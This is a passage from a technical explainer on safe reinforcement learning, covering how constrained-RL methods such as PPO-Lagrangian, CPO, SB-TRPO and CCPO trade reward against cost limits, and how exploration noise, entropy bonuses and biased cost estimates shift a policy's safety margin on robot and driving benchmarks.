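The humanoid earns reward for what the limit restricts, so meeting the limit lowered its reward by more than half. Reducing the cost from 12 with PPO-Lagrangian to 1 with the fixed penalty lowered the reward by only another 9%.

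The count of safe settings exaggerates some differences. PPO-Lagrangian failed in one setting, with a cost of 25.3. PID failed in five, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, but a slightly stricter limit during training could correct this. CRPO's costs of 29 to 36 on the three humanoid speed tasks and Sauté's costs of several hundred are more serious failures.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35. Tightening the limit by 10 lowered the reward much more than loosening it by 10 raised it, as theory predicts for the best policies.

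Final scores don't show violations during training. On the easiest humanoid speed task, PPO-Lagrangian, PID and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but finished within it. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself.

### Caution or unfinished training?

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of 24 settings, but some of those safe policies do nothing useful. In one task, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. At the hardest level, PPO-Lagrangian, PID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO all had costs between 1.1 and 1.4 or slightly more, and all five count as safe. None had a reward above 0.1, while unconstrained PPO had a reward of 15.6.

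Comparing a policy with a second one can show whether its low reward was necessary for safety. On the humanoid speed task, FOCOPS earned 4% of PPO's reward at a cost of 3.1. The fixed-penalty policy earned almost ten times as much as FOCOPS at a cost of 1.0, so FOCOPS's low cost can't account for its low reward.

Another humanoid task has a low ceiling, and at its easiest level even unconstrained PPO met the limit, with a reward of 5,230 and a cost of 20.2. PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of only 2,793 and a cost of 6.4. No method exceeded the limit during training, so PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier, which started at zero, should not have risen. Its larger safety margin was probably a side effect of learning less well.

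The clearest evidence comes from changing PPO's clip value, which controls how far one round of training may change the action probabilities and has nothing to do with safety. Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task where a point robot pushes a block to a goal. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25 to 81, while its cost barely changed, from 24.6 to 24.9. At the higher clip value, the policy had used up its cost limit but earned less than a third of the reward available at that cost. These figures are averages over three runs, but PID and P3O improved by similar amounts.

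Unconstrained PPO doesn't give a reliable upper bound on reward either. On the pushing task, PPO with the original clip value earned a reward of 64.5 at a cost of 228, which is less reward than the retuned policy earned within the limit. On the middle level of the goal task, PPO earned only 30.0, while FOCOPS earned 73.3. Removing the limit can't lower the best achievable reward, so PPO must have fallen well short of it.

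Starting training from an unconstrained PPO policy can help. On the hardest version of a task where a robot walks along a path with hazards, policies trained from scratch left much of the cost limit unused, while those that started from the PPO policy used more of it and performed better. The same approach failed on a task where a robot arm reaches for targets, because every method except FOCOPS then exceeded the limit.

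### A method designed for a limit of zero

When the cost limit is zero, both CPO and Lagrange multipliers can stop a policy from learning its task. Kanwar and colleagues designed SB-TRPO to avoid this by requiring a smaller reduction in cost in each round.

SB-TRPO starts by computing two steps within the trust region. The step Δ_r raises the reward as much as possible, and Δ_c lowers the cost as much as possible. The method then mixes them:

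Δ = (1 − μ) Δ_r + μ Δ_c

It chooses the smallest weight μ between 0 and 1 for which the predicted cost falls by at least a fraction β of what Δ_c alone would achieve. The designer sets β, the safety bias. If Δ_r already lowers the cost enough, μ is zero. Otherwise:

μ = ( ⟨g_c, Δ_r⟩ − β⟨g_c, Δ_c⟩ ) / ( ⟨g_c, Δ_r⟩ − ⟨g_c, Δ_c⟩ )

For the two-parameter policy with g_r = (0.3, 0.1), g_c = (0, 2) and steps of length up to 3, Δ_r raises the cost by 1.9 and Δ_c lowers it by 6. If the policy has a cost of 10, the choice of β gives these results:

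| Safety bias β | Weight μ on the cost step | Change in cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | −3.6 | +0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | −4.5 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | −5.4 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | −6.0 | −0.30 |

The last row is CPO's recovery step. A lower β lowers the cost by less but leaves more room to raise the reward. The best step that lowers the cost by 4.5 would raise the reward by 0.37, but Kanwar and colleagues use the mixture instead because computing that step is often numerically fragile for large networks.

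They prove that a small enough step lowers the cost unless the cost gradient is zero. They also prove that such a step raises the reward if Δ_c alone would not reduce it. In the example, Δ_c does reduce the reward, so the guarantee of a higher reward doesn't apply. The proof assumes exact gradients.

### How often policies finish a run without a violation

Kanwar and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on eight tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium*, with the navigation tasks at their hardest level. Point and car robots had to reach goals, push boxes, press buttons or drive in circles, while a hopping robot and a swimming robot had speed limits. They trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds. They set β = 0.75 for SB-TRPO on every task and gave the other methods a cost limit of zero.

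Average cost is a poor measure of whether a policy meets a hard constraint, so the tests also used two other measures. Safety probability is the share of runs with no violation. Safe reward is the average reward over all runs, with any run that had a violation counted as zero. For example, a policy that earns 4 in every run but violates the constraint in half of them has a safe reward of 2.

The results for the point robot driving to goals were:

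| Method | Safe reward | Safety probability | Ordinary reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 0.34 | 6.5 | 88 |
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 0.68 | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 0.47 | 2.8 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 17 |
| CPO | −1.3 | 0.86 | −1.5 | 9.3 |

SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had almost the same average cost, and both would meet a cost limit of 25. But the TRPO-Lagrangian robot made almost no progress towards its goals, while SB-TRPO's earned over 20 times as much reward. About a third of SB-TRPO's runs contained a violation, and the average cost in those runs was 56. A fifth of TRPO-Lagrangian's runs contained one, with an average cost of about 80.

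Safe reward counts a run with a collision as earning nothing. FOCOPS had the highest safe reward even though it violated the constraint in two runs out of three, because it earned so much in the rest. Losing the reward for a run is far too small a penalty if a collision could injure someone, so a designer needs to set a minimum safety probability before comparing safe rewards.

None of these methods comes close to satisfying a hard constraint on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO's safety probability was between 0.66 and 0.79 when the robots had to reach goals or push boxes. CPO reached a safety probability of 0.93 with a car pushing a box, but its safe reward was −1.3. SB-TRPO's safety probability was at least 0.98 on the circling task and the two speed tasks.

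Part of the difficulty is that the cost signal contains no information about near misses, and nothing in training rewarded the policies for keeping a safety margin. In the circling task, some SB-TRPO policies reached a cost near zero and later violated the limit again for a while. Kanwar and colleagues attribute this to the update rule, which ignores how far a safe policy is from the unsafe region.

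### Why CPO gets stuck

Robots trained with CPO often end up somewhere safe that offers no reward, such as a corner without hazards. To reach a goal from there, a partly trained robot has to drive past hazards and will sometimes touch one. CPO rejects any update that it predicts will raise the cost above zero, so the robot stays where it is.

Kanwar and colleagues looked for signs of this in the policy updates. A small update raises the reward if it is less than 90° from the reward gradient and lowers it if the angle is larger. While a car was learning to drive in circles, CPO's updates were mostly at around 90° or more, so they rarely improved the reward. SB-TRPO's were mostly between 60° and 70°, where a step gains between a third and a half as much reward as a step of the same length straight along the gradient. SB-TRPO's updates also stayed well below 75° from the direction that lowers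 cost fastest, so they improved both reward and cost.

The angles show that most of CPO's updates did not increase reward. In videos of the resulting behaviour, the CPO car moved back and forth near the centre of the circle, far from the boundary it had to stay inside, while SB-TRPO's car drove around the circle and also stayed inside the boundary. Both had a safety probability of 0.99, so CPO's larger distance from the boundary had not made it measurably safer. Its safe reward was 0.96, compared with 7.5 for SB-TRPO.

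CPO doesn't always get stuck. With the hopping robot, it had no violations and a safe reward of 880, slightly more than SB-TRPO's 860. A robot that hops too fast can probably slow down gradually while still earning reward, whereas a robot in a corner has to cross a dangerous area first.

### Choosing a point between safety and reward

The safety bias gives the designer some control over how conservative the final policy is. Kanwar and colleagues varied β from 0.6 to 0.9 on two tasks, a point robot pressing buttons and a car driving to goals. Higher values gave a higher safety probability and less reward, and the results lay close to a straight line. Most of the other methods either had negative reward or fell below this line, meaning that some value of β gave more reward at the same safety probability.

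The line shows the trade-off SB-TRPO reached in 20 million steps, which may not be the best the task allows. When Kanwar and colleagues trained the button-pressing robot for 125% longer, its reward and cost both kept improving. More training might therefore recover some of the reward that a designer seems to give up for safety at β = 0.9.

Five seeds also leave some uncertainty about small differences. In the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval after five runs extended about 22% on either side of the average score. Scores from three runs were sometimes similar by chance, which made the interval misleadingly narrow.

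### A braking task with a known answer

For most benchmark tasks, nobody knows the best reward a safe policy could earn, but emergency braking is simple enough that researchers can calculate it. Hao and colleagues used their braking task to test a method called cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO).

CCPO tackles the missing information about near misses by training a network to estimate future risk. Let u(s) be the unsafety of a state, which is 0 if the state meets the limit and approaches 1 as the violation grows. The risk F of a state is then:

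F(s) = u(s) + γ( 1 − u(s) ) E[ F(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. If u is either 0 or 1 and nothing is random, F equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, the risk is 0.37 when a crash is 100 steps away and 0.90 when it is 10 steps away. The policy can therefore learn that it is heading for trouble while its cost is still zero.

If the direction that raises reward conflicts with the direction that lowers risk, CCPO removes from each the part that opposes the other, scales the results to equal length and combines them. For the two-parameter policy, suppose that risk has the same gradient as cost. The two directions are then (0.3, 0.1) and (0, −2), and the correction changes them to (0.3, 0) and (0.6, −1.8). A step of length 3 in the combined direction raises the reward by 0.55 and lowers the cost by 3.5. Hao and colleagues prove that every such update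 improves both quantities if the gradients are exact and the step size is small enough. If the directions are almost exactly opposed, CCPO follows only the one that lowers risk.

In the braking task, a policy must never hit the obstacle, and its score depends on its speed and how hard and abruptly it brakes. Hao and colleagues calculated the best possible score from each of 15 starting states and compared each trained policy's score with it. CCPO and CPO stopped in time from all 15 states. PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP (another method that restricts each update) each failed the stopping condition from at least one.

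CCPO and CPO tied on constraint violations, but CCPO's driving was on average 1.05% worse than the optimum and CPO's was 39% worse. The optimum already includes whatever safety requires, so none of CPO's 39% was needed to avoid the obstacle. It is unclear from this figure whether CPO braked too early or just clumsily. CCPO's plotted runs almost coincided with the optimal ones near the edge of the region from which the car can still stop, and differed slightly in the middle of it.

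The simulated car faces no disturbances, so a policy that kept a margin against them would score worse on this benchmark but might be better for a real car.

Hao and colleagues also ran CCPO on four navigation tasks where the optimum is unknown. The table gives the violation rate and the reward for three of these tasks. FRI is a method that learns which states are safe under the current policy and tries to enlarge that set.

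| Method | Point robot | Car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9%, reward 23.7 | 0.5%, reward 28.6 | 4.5%, reward 13.9 |
| FRI | 4.8%, reward 18.1 | 6.6%, reward 30.7 | 83.6%, reward 25.9 |
| P3O | 17.4%, reward 6.8 | 12.6%, reward 7.8 | 7.3%, reward 0.6 |
| CPO | 50.2%, reward 22.4 | 46.9%, reward 12.7 | 26.1%, reward 17.7 |

(CPO's reward with the point robot was −1.5 in the test by Kanwar and colleagues, so the two set-ups clearly differ and the numbers are not comparable.)

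With the point robot, CCPO had a tenth of CPO's violation rate and slightly more reward, so CPO's extra violations brought no gain in reward. P3O also violated the limit less often than CPO, but it lost most of the reward, and CCPO's result shows that this loss was avoidable. With the racing car, CCPO's violation rate was about a sixth of CPO's, but its reward was 22% lower. We can't tell how much of that 22% loss was necessary for safety without a known optimum or another policy that is equally safe and earns more.

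## How does random action during training change the margin?

A training program has to try actions that the current policy wouldn't normally choose, or it would never discover better ones. Near a limit, a random action can cause a violation. If the training method counts those violations against the policy, the policy learns to keep away from the limit. Otherwise, it can end up at the limit. Engineers often switch the randomness off before they use the policy, which can change the margin again.

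### Walking beside a cliff

Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, produces both outcomes on a grid 4 cells high and 12 cells wide. A robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping into a cliff cell gives −100 and sends the robot back to the start.

The shortest path takes 13 steps, going one up, eleven to the right along the cliff's edge, and one down. A path along the top row takes 17 steps and leaves two empty rows between the robot and the cliff.

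During training, the robot takes the action it currently rates best 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. In each of the ten cells beside the cliff, it therefore steps off with a probability of 0.1/4 = 2.5%. The chance of falling somewhere along the edge is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

After a fall the robot has to cross again, so it falls about 0.29 times per run on average. Each fall loses about 105 units of reward, including those lost to wasted steps. If we ignore slips in other directions, the edge path earns about −43 per run, compared with −17 for the top row. Without random actions, the edge path would earn −13 and the top row would still earn −17.

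Two algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, can train on this same noisy behaviour and learn different paths. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′)
- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, b), the maximum over all actions b

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the robot takes there, random or not. In a cell beside the cliff, a′ is a step off the cliff 2.5% of the time. This lowers SARSA's estimate by about 2.6 for each such cell, or 26 for all ten. The longer path through the upper part of the grid loses only 4, so SARSA learns that path.

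Q-learning's target uses the value of only the best next action, which is never a step off the edge. It therefore learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the robot keeps falling off for as long as the random actions continue. As a result, Q-learning collects less reward than SARSA during training, although its policy is better once the random actions stop.

SARSA keeps its margin only while training includes enough random actions. By the same estimate, the edge path earns more than the top row once random actions make up less than about 1.5% of all actions. If training gradually reduces that share to zero, both algorithms converge to the edge path.

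### Noise and the cost limit

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO measure cost on runs with randomly drawn actions. Like SARSA, they count the violations that their own noise causes.

Suppose the car's policy sets an average speed, and normally distributed noise shifts the actual speed independently at each step. The table shows the highest average speed that meets two of the limits on a road with a 20 m/s speed limit.

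| Standard deviation of the noise | At most 25 speeding steps per drive on average | Speeding in at most 2.5% of drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 19.8 m/s | 19.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s | 19.0 m/s | 18.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 18.0 m/s | 15.9 m/s |

The noise creates an unintended back-off, as the wandering of the cruise control does in the process-control example. If the limit on violations is exactly zero, no average speed is low enough, because noise drawn from a bell curve has no largest value. Every round of training then contains some violations, so a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising.

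### Paying a policy to be random

Some algorithms reward the policy for choosing random actions instead of forcing random actions on it. They use entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. One that picks among four actions with equal probability has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Entropy-regularised training then maximises:

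E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(sₜ) ) ]

The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp( q(s, a)/α ), where q is the expected total of reward and later entropy bonuses. At a low temperature, it almost always takes the action with the highest q, and at a high temperature, it chooses almost evenly among all actions.

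Researchers developed the bonus mainly to improve exploration. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues argue that it also produces a safety margin when some actions are forbidden. A safe policy can spread its probability only over actions that keep the machine inside the viability kernel, so its entropy in any state is at most:

ln(number of safe actions in that state)

A robot in the middle of a grid has four safe actions. Beside a cliff it has three, so its maximum entropy falls from 1.39 to 1.10, and each step there lowers the largest possible entropy bonus by 0.29α. An extra step loses 1 unit of reward, so taking one elsewhere to avoid a step beside the cliff is worth it at α = 4, where the bonus falls by 1.15, but not at α = 1, where it falls by 0.29.

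The effect spreads away from the edge and weakens with distance. Because the policy makes moves towards the edge less likely, its choices one row farther away are also less evenly spread, which makes that row slightly less attractive too. The policy still gives these moves some probability, because excluding them would reduce the entropy further.

Counting the safe actions along a path would be a poorer measure of room to manoeuvre than the entropy bonus. A state might offer several safe actions, most of which lead to a state with only one. The count would rate the first state highly even for a policy that has to avoid most of its safe actions. A policy receives the entropy bonus only if it uses those actions, including the ones that leave it few options later.

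Massiani and colleagues computed the best policies for a small grid with three cliff cells, a fence that made falling impossible, and a column of target cells on the right. As the temperature rose, the most likely path moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. When they removed the reward and kept only the entropy bonus, a robot starting on the left headed for the top left corner instead of the target.

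Because the bonus is part of the objective, both on-policy algorithms like SARSA and algorithms that can learn from old data, like Q-learning, produce this margin.

### What higher temperature provably does

Part of the argument has a short proof. Let policy 1 be the best safe policy at temperature α₁, and policy 2 the best safe policy at a higher temperature α₂. Let G be a policy's expected discounted reward and S its expected total discounted entropy.

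1. Policy 1 is best at α₁, so G₁ + α₁S₁ ≥ G₂ + α₁S₂.
2. Policy 2 is best at α₂, so G₂ + α₂S₂ ≥ G₁ + α₂S₁.
3. Adding the two gives (α₂ − α₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so S₂ is at least S₁.

Raising the temperature therefore never lowers the entropy of the best policy. The first inequality then implies that a higher temperature never raises that policy's reward. Massiani and colleagues also prove that, as the temperature grows without bound, the best policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone.

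They give experimental evidence that a policy with more entropy survives stronger disturbances, but they don't prove it. They call the link an interpretation and leave its formal treatment to later work.

### The pendulum and the hopper

Massiani and colleagues trained policies with soft actor-critic, an entropy-regularised algorithm, at ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1. They trained 25 policies at each temperature, each with a different random seed.

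In the first task, a pendulum starts upright and earns the most reward by leaning at 40°. It fails if it reaches 90°, which ends the run and incurs a penalty of 90. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum at 40°, so that angle is already outside the viability kernel, and the reward pulls the policy towards the kernel's edge. In the second task, a one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward and staying upright, and incurs a penalty if it falls.

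The tests used each policy's mode, which always takes the most likely action. They added a random disturbance to the action at every step, drawn uniformly from a range such as −1 to 1. Training had included no such disturbance. Each policy ran 100 times, and a run counted as a success if the machine never failed.

| Temperature | Pendulum, disturbance ±1 | Pendulum, ±2 | Hopper, none | Hopper, ±0.5 | Hopper, ±1 |
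|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The strongest disturbance in each task was as large as the strongest action the policy could take. Every pendulum policy succeeded without a disturbance, so only tests that pushed the pendulum separated the policy at temperature 0.1 from the others. At higher temperatures, the pendulum settled closer to upright, which earned less reward and left more room for error.

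The hopper's results are harder to interpret. Its gait slowed as the temperature rose, and at high temperatures some policies stood still and collected only the reward for staying upright. Standing still is arguably the most robust behaviour, but it doesn't complete the task. Success rates also varied widely between seeds, averaging 48% with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points at temperature 1 and a disturbance of ±1. Even without disturbances, 11% of runs failed at temperature 1, so 0.8 looks like a better choice.

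The test disturbance was random, independent from step to step, and applied to the actions, so it resembled the randomness that the bonus rewards. The experiments don't test disturbances that could push a machine the same way for many steps, such as a steady headwind or a biased sensor. They also don't compare adjusting the temperature with a more direct method, such as training the pendulum with a failure angle of 70° instead of 90°.

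### Why the penalty has to rise with the temperature

Building the fence in the grid required knowing in advance which actions were safe. In most tasks, the training program has to discourage failure with a penalty p instead. When the machine has no random disturbances, a large enough fixed penalty can recover the constrained optimum if there is no entropy bonus. The bonus keeps the probability of every action above zero, so no finite penalty recovers the optimum exactly.

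Suppose a robot beside the cliff has three equally good safe actions, and the fatal one is worse by an amount D. The probability of the fatal action is then:

1 / ( 1 + 3 exp(D/α) )

With D = 10, this is 0.0015% at temperature α = 1, 4.3% at α = 5 and 10.9% at α = 10. To keep it at 0.0015% when α rises from 1 to 10, D must rise from 10 to 100.

Raising the temperature moves the most likely path away from the cliff, but it also makes the policy more likely to take a fatal step. On a grid without the fence, Massiani and colleagues found that the smallest penalty that kept the policy's most likely actions safe rose with the temperature, so any fixed penalty eventually became too small.

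Part of the reason is what happened after a fall. The cliff trapped the robot, but the robot could still choose among four actions that did nothing, so it kept collecting the full bonus for choosing randomly, 1.39α per step. With the discount factor of 0.95 used there, the bonus adds up to 1.39α/0.05, or about 28α, which is 111 units of reward at α = 4. The trapped robot also stopped losing 1 unit of reward per step.

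In the pendulum and hopper tasks, failure ended the run, so the policy lost all later bonuses. This loss acts as an extra penalty that grows automatically with the temperature. If the run continues after a violation, as it does when a robot crosses a hazard in *Safety-Gymnasium*, this extra penalty is absent and the designer has more reason to increase p.

Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any temperature and any small tolerance, every penalty above some finite threshold keeps the probability of each action that leaves the viability kernel at or below the tolerance. Such a penalty also makes the policy almost the same as the one a fence would produce. If the tolerance is small enough, the policy's most probable action is always safe. The proof covers machines with finitely many states and actions and no random disturbances. It does not provide a simple value for the penalty, and a very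 large penalty can make training with neural networks numerically unstable.

Many training programs lower the temperature as learning progresses, since less exploration is necessary towards the end. Massiani and colleagues also advise against this if the designer wants the policy to tolerate disturbances, because it removes the margin just before deployment, much as reducing exploration does for SARSA beside the cliff.

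### Switching the randomness off

According to *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024), policies that act randomly typically fail the reliability, safety and traceability standards of industrial applications. A fairly common solution is to train with noise and deploy the same policy without it. But the cost measured during training is that of the noisy policy, and the deployed policy's cost can differ.

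The constraint cost often falls when the noise is turned off after training. The car that trained with noise of 0.5 m/s learned to average 19 m/s and used its whole cost limit of 25. Without the noise, it drives at a steady 19 m/s and never speeds, so all 25 units are slack. It could drive at 20 m/s and cover 5% more distance. The lost distance isn't a waste if gusts shift the car's speed about as much as the training noise did, because the car then still needs the margin.

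Removing the randomness can also raise the cost. Suppose the car has a cost limit of 35 and picks one of two policies before each drive, a fast one with a cost of 40 or a brisk one with a cost of 20. If it picks the fast policy 75% of the time, its expected cost is exactly 35. If the engineer then makes the car always use the more likely policy, its cost rises to 40, which is 5 over the limit.

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound the size of the change:

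| cost with noise − cost without noise | ≤ L σ √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each action, n is the number of actions the policy sets at each step (one per motor, for example), and L is a limit on how quickly the expected cost can change with the actions, which grows with the length of the run. The bound is the same in both directions, so the designer can't use it to predict whether the deployed policy will be more conservative or more aggressive.

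It also assumes that the cost changes smoothly with the actions. A 0-or-1 cost for speeding can break this assumption once the noise is gone. With a limit of 20 m/s, a car that holds 19.99 m/s for 1,000 steps has a cost of zero, while one that holds 20.01 m/s has a cost of 1,000, and no finite L covers that jump.

*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) contains a more specific result for tasks in which a machine must finish close to a target state. The noise-free policy misses the permitted range by at most:

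average miss with noise + ½ × C × (sum of the noise variances over all steps)

C measures the curvature of the relation between the actions and the final state. If the relation is linear, C is zero, and the noise-free policy's miss is no larger than the noisy policy's average miss.

In an extreme case, curvature can make a policy that always hits its target with noise miss when the noise is removed. Suppose a single action u moves a machine to position u², and the noise changes the action by either +0.1 or −0.1. A policy with an average action of 0 then always finishes at 0.01. If the target is exactly 0.01, the noisy policy never misses, but the noise-free policy finishes at 0 and misses by 0.01, the most the bound allows (C is 2 and the variance is 0.01). The miss in a real task may be much smaller than the bound, but a successful test with noise doesn't rule out a miss as large as the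 bound.

### Measured effects of removing the noise

Montenegro and colleagues compared noisy and noise-free policies on several simulated tasks. They tested both action noise, which changes each action separately, and parameter noise, which changes the policy's parameters once at the start of each run.

In a simple control task with a cost limit of 0.9, turning off the action noise used in training clearly lowered the policies' costs, and they consistently met the limit. Their return stayed about the same. On a grid with walls, turning the noise off made almost no difference to reward or cost.

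They then trained a swimming robot and a hopping robot with a cost for the energy used by their motors, adding noise with a variance from 0.01 to 1. The more noise they used in training, the more the cost changed when they removed it. Such a gap is to be expected with an energy cost. If the cost is the square of the action, noise with a variance of 1 adds 1 to the average cost of every step, or 100 over 100 steps, and removing the noise removes that added cost.

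Training with very little noise would keep the two costs close together but make learning harder. The variance of the estimated policy gradient has an upper bound proportional to 1/σ², so cutting the noise to a tenth raises that bound a hundredfold. In the experiments with the two robots, among the policies that met the limit with noise removed after training, the one with the highest return had been trained with a middle level of noise. Learning was less steady with action noise than with parameter noise, but too much parameter noise could stop the policy from learning well. Each result comes from five runs with linear policies, so the best noise level for a neural network may be quite different.

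Training and deployment can differ for reasons other than the noise. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems from operations research, also produced gaps between training and evaluation. For methods that reuse old data, it attributes the gaps to data that no longer match the current policy, and for P3O, to a penalty that adapts late or unsteadily. A designer who sees the cost jump at deployment therefore can't assume that the missing noise caused it.

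A theoretical guarantee may also apply to something other than the deployed policy. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, point out that some guarantees cover only the average over all rounds of training. Rounds over the limit and rounds under it can cancel out, and averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't generally produce a sensible policy. For their method, which uses a squared penalty, they prove that the final policy comes within a chosen tolerance of both the best objective and the limit. The objective rewards visiting many different states and actions, and the guarantee covers the policy with its randomness left on, not the version that always takes its most likely action.

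The direct remedy is to run the noise-free policy in the simulator and measure its cost before deployment. For the car, this would reveal the 25 units of slack. The engineer could then continue training with noise of 0.1 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s, which would raise the average speed from 19.0 to 19.8 m/s and reduce the safety margin from 1 m/s to 0.2 m/s.

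## What do errors in estimated cost do to a policy near the limit?

Running a policy in a simulator gives only an estimate of its cost. Random errors make some estimates too low and others too high, but these errors shrink as the training program averages more runs. Systematic errors push most estimates the same way, so averaging doesn't remove them. If the estimates are too low, a policy can exceed the limit while appearing to meet it, and if they are too high, it stays further below the limit than intended.

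### Random error and the number of runs

Suppose again that the cost limit is 25 and the cost of single drives has a standard deviation of 20. The average over N drives then has a standard error of 20/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many drives. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate puts a policy on the wrong side of the limit this often:

| Drives per estimate | Standard error | Policy 2 units from the limit | Policy 5 units from the limit |
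|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 38% | 21% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 33% | 13% |
| 100 | 2 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 1 | 2.3% | Almost never |

The percentages are the same for policies above and below the limit. A policy with a true cost of exactly 25 appears to break the limit about half the time, however many drives go into the estimate. More drives only reduce the size of the error. In their tests of SB-TRPO, Kanwar and colleagues used 20,000 steps per round, enough for 20 runs of 1,000 steps.

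Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why errors in estimated cost do more harm than errors in estimated reward. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Training compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit, so a small error near that limit can move the Lagrange multiplier in the wrong direction.

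When the limit is zero, the only mistake random errors can cause is to make an unsafe policy look safe. A policy that never collides always has a measured cost of zero. One that collides in 1% of drives also has a measured cost of zero in 82% of estimates based on 20 drives, and in 37% of those based on 100. An engineer needs about 300 drives without a collision to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

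### How many runs keep the next policy safe

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that should yield a policy within the limit whenever training stops. If the program knew the cost and the gradients exactly, each small enough update would turn one safe policy into another. Since it has only estimates, they calculate how many runs make the next policy safe with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. For very small updates, their condition on the cost estimate is roughly:

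N > 2σ² ln(1/δ) / (k × slack)²

Here σ is the largest total cost that a run could have, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the algorithm's settings. A similar condition applies to the error in the gradient. Halving the slack quadruples the number of runs needed, and this number grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit.

The formula requires a lot of data because it allows for the widest possible spread of costs. For the car with γ = 0.99, σ is 100. With 2 units of slack, k = 0.5 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 60,000 drives per round.

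Far fewer runs were enough in a simple simulation where a vehicle had to steer around five obstacles and reach a target within 50 steps. With 10 runs per estimate, fewer than 0.4% of the policies produced during training were unsafe, and with 400 runs none were. Learning also took fewer rounds with 400 runs, although each round needed 40 times as much driving.

With 100 runs per estimate, 99.96% of the new algorithm's policies met the limit, compared with 99.88% of CPO's. For a multiplier method, the share was 27% when the multiplier started at 0 and 85% when it started at 4. On a second vehicle, which had to turn before it could change direction, the new algorithm and CPO were again almost equally safe, but the new algorithm earned clearly more reward.

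Mestres and colleagues judged safety by the estimated cost, so with 10 runs they may have counted some unsafe policies as safe in these percentages, and some safe ones as unsafe. Their cost varied with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which made near misses informative, so a cost that registers only collisions would probably need more runs. "Safe" here means meeting a limit on expected cost. With the settings for the first vehicle, that limit guarantees only that about half of all runs are free of collisions.

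### Why cheap-looking actions cost more than predicted

Most methods also train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of a state or an action. They steer the policy towards actions with lower predicted costs, which turns random errors in the predictions into systematic ones.

Suppose four actions have the same true cost, and the critic predicts each cost with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05. The critic will usually underestimate the cost of the action with the lowest prediction, by 0.051 on average.

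The critic's own training then spreads this error. As in SARSA, its target for an action includes γ times the prediction for the next action. If every state adds a fresh underestimate, the bias builds up to:

0.99 × 0.051 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 5

A policy with a predicted cost of 25 would then have a true cost of about 30. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the policy always picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, so the bias in a real task may be much smaller.

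Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested whether critics underestimate cost in CPO and the PID update by comparing their predictions with the average cost of 1,000 runs. The predictions were consistently too low during training in several tasks. These underestimates make dangerous actions with a high reward look safe, so the policy keeps choosing them.

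The effect of these errors depends on which cost a method compares with the limit. CPO and the PID update measure cost on fresh runs, so a violation eventually shows up and the method can respond. Some methods that reuse old data instead compare the critic's prediction with the limit, so a violation can remain hidden. Wu and colleagues tested one of these, soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, and found that it severely underestimated cost and complied poorly with the limit.

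Rare costs make the problem worse. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found that policies broke the limit early in training on navigation tasks, while critics were underestimating the cost. Changing how the robot explored made little difference, and they conclude that underestimated cost is the main bottleneck in such tasks.

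### Adding cost near remembered hazards

The remedy of Gao and colleagues, called MICE, stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It then adds an artificial cost to states that resemble them:

extra cost = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) )

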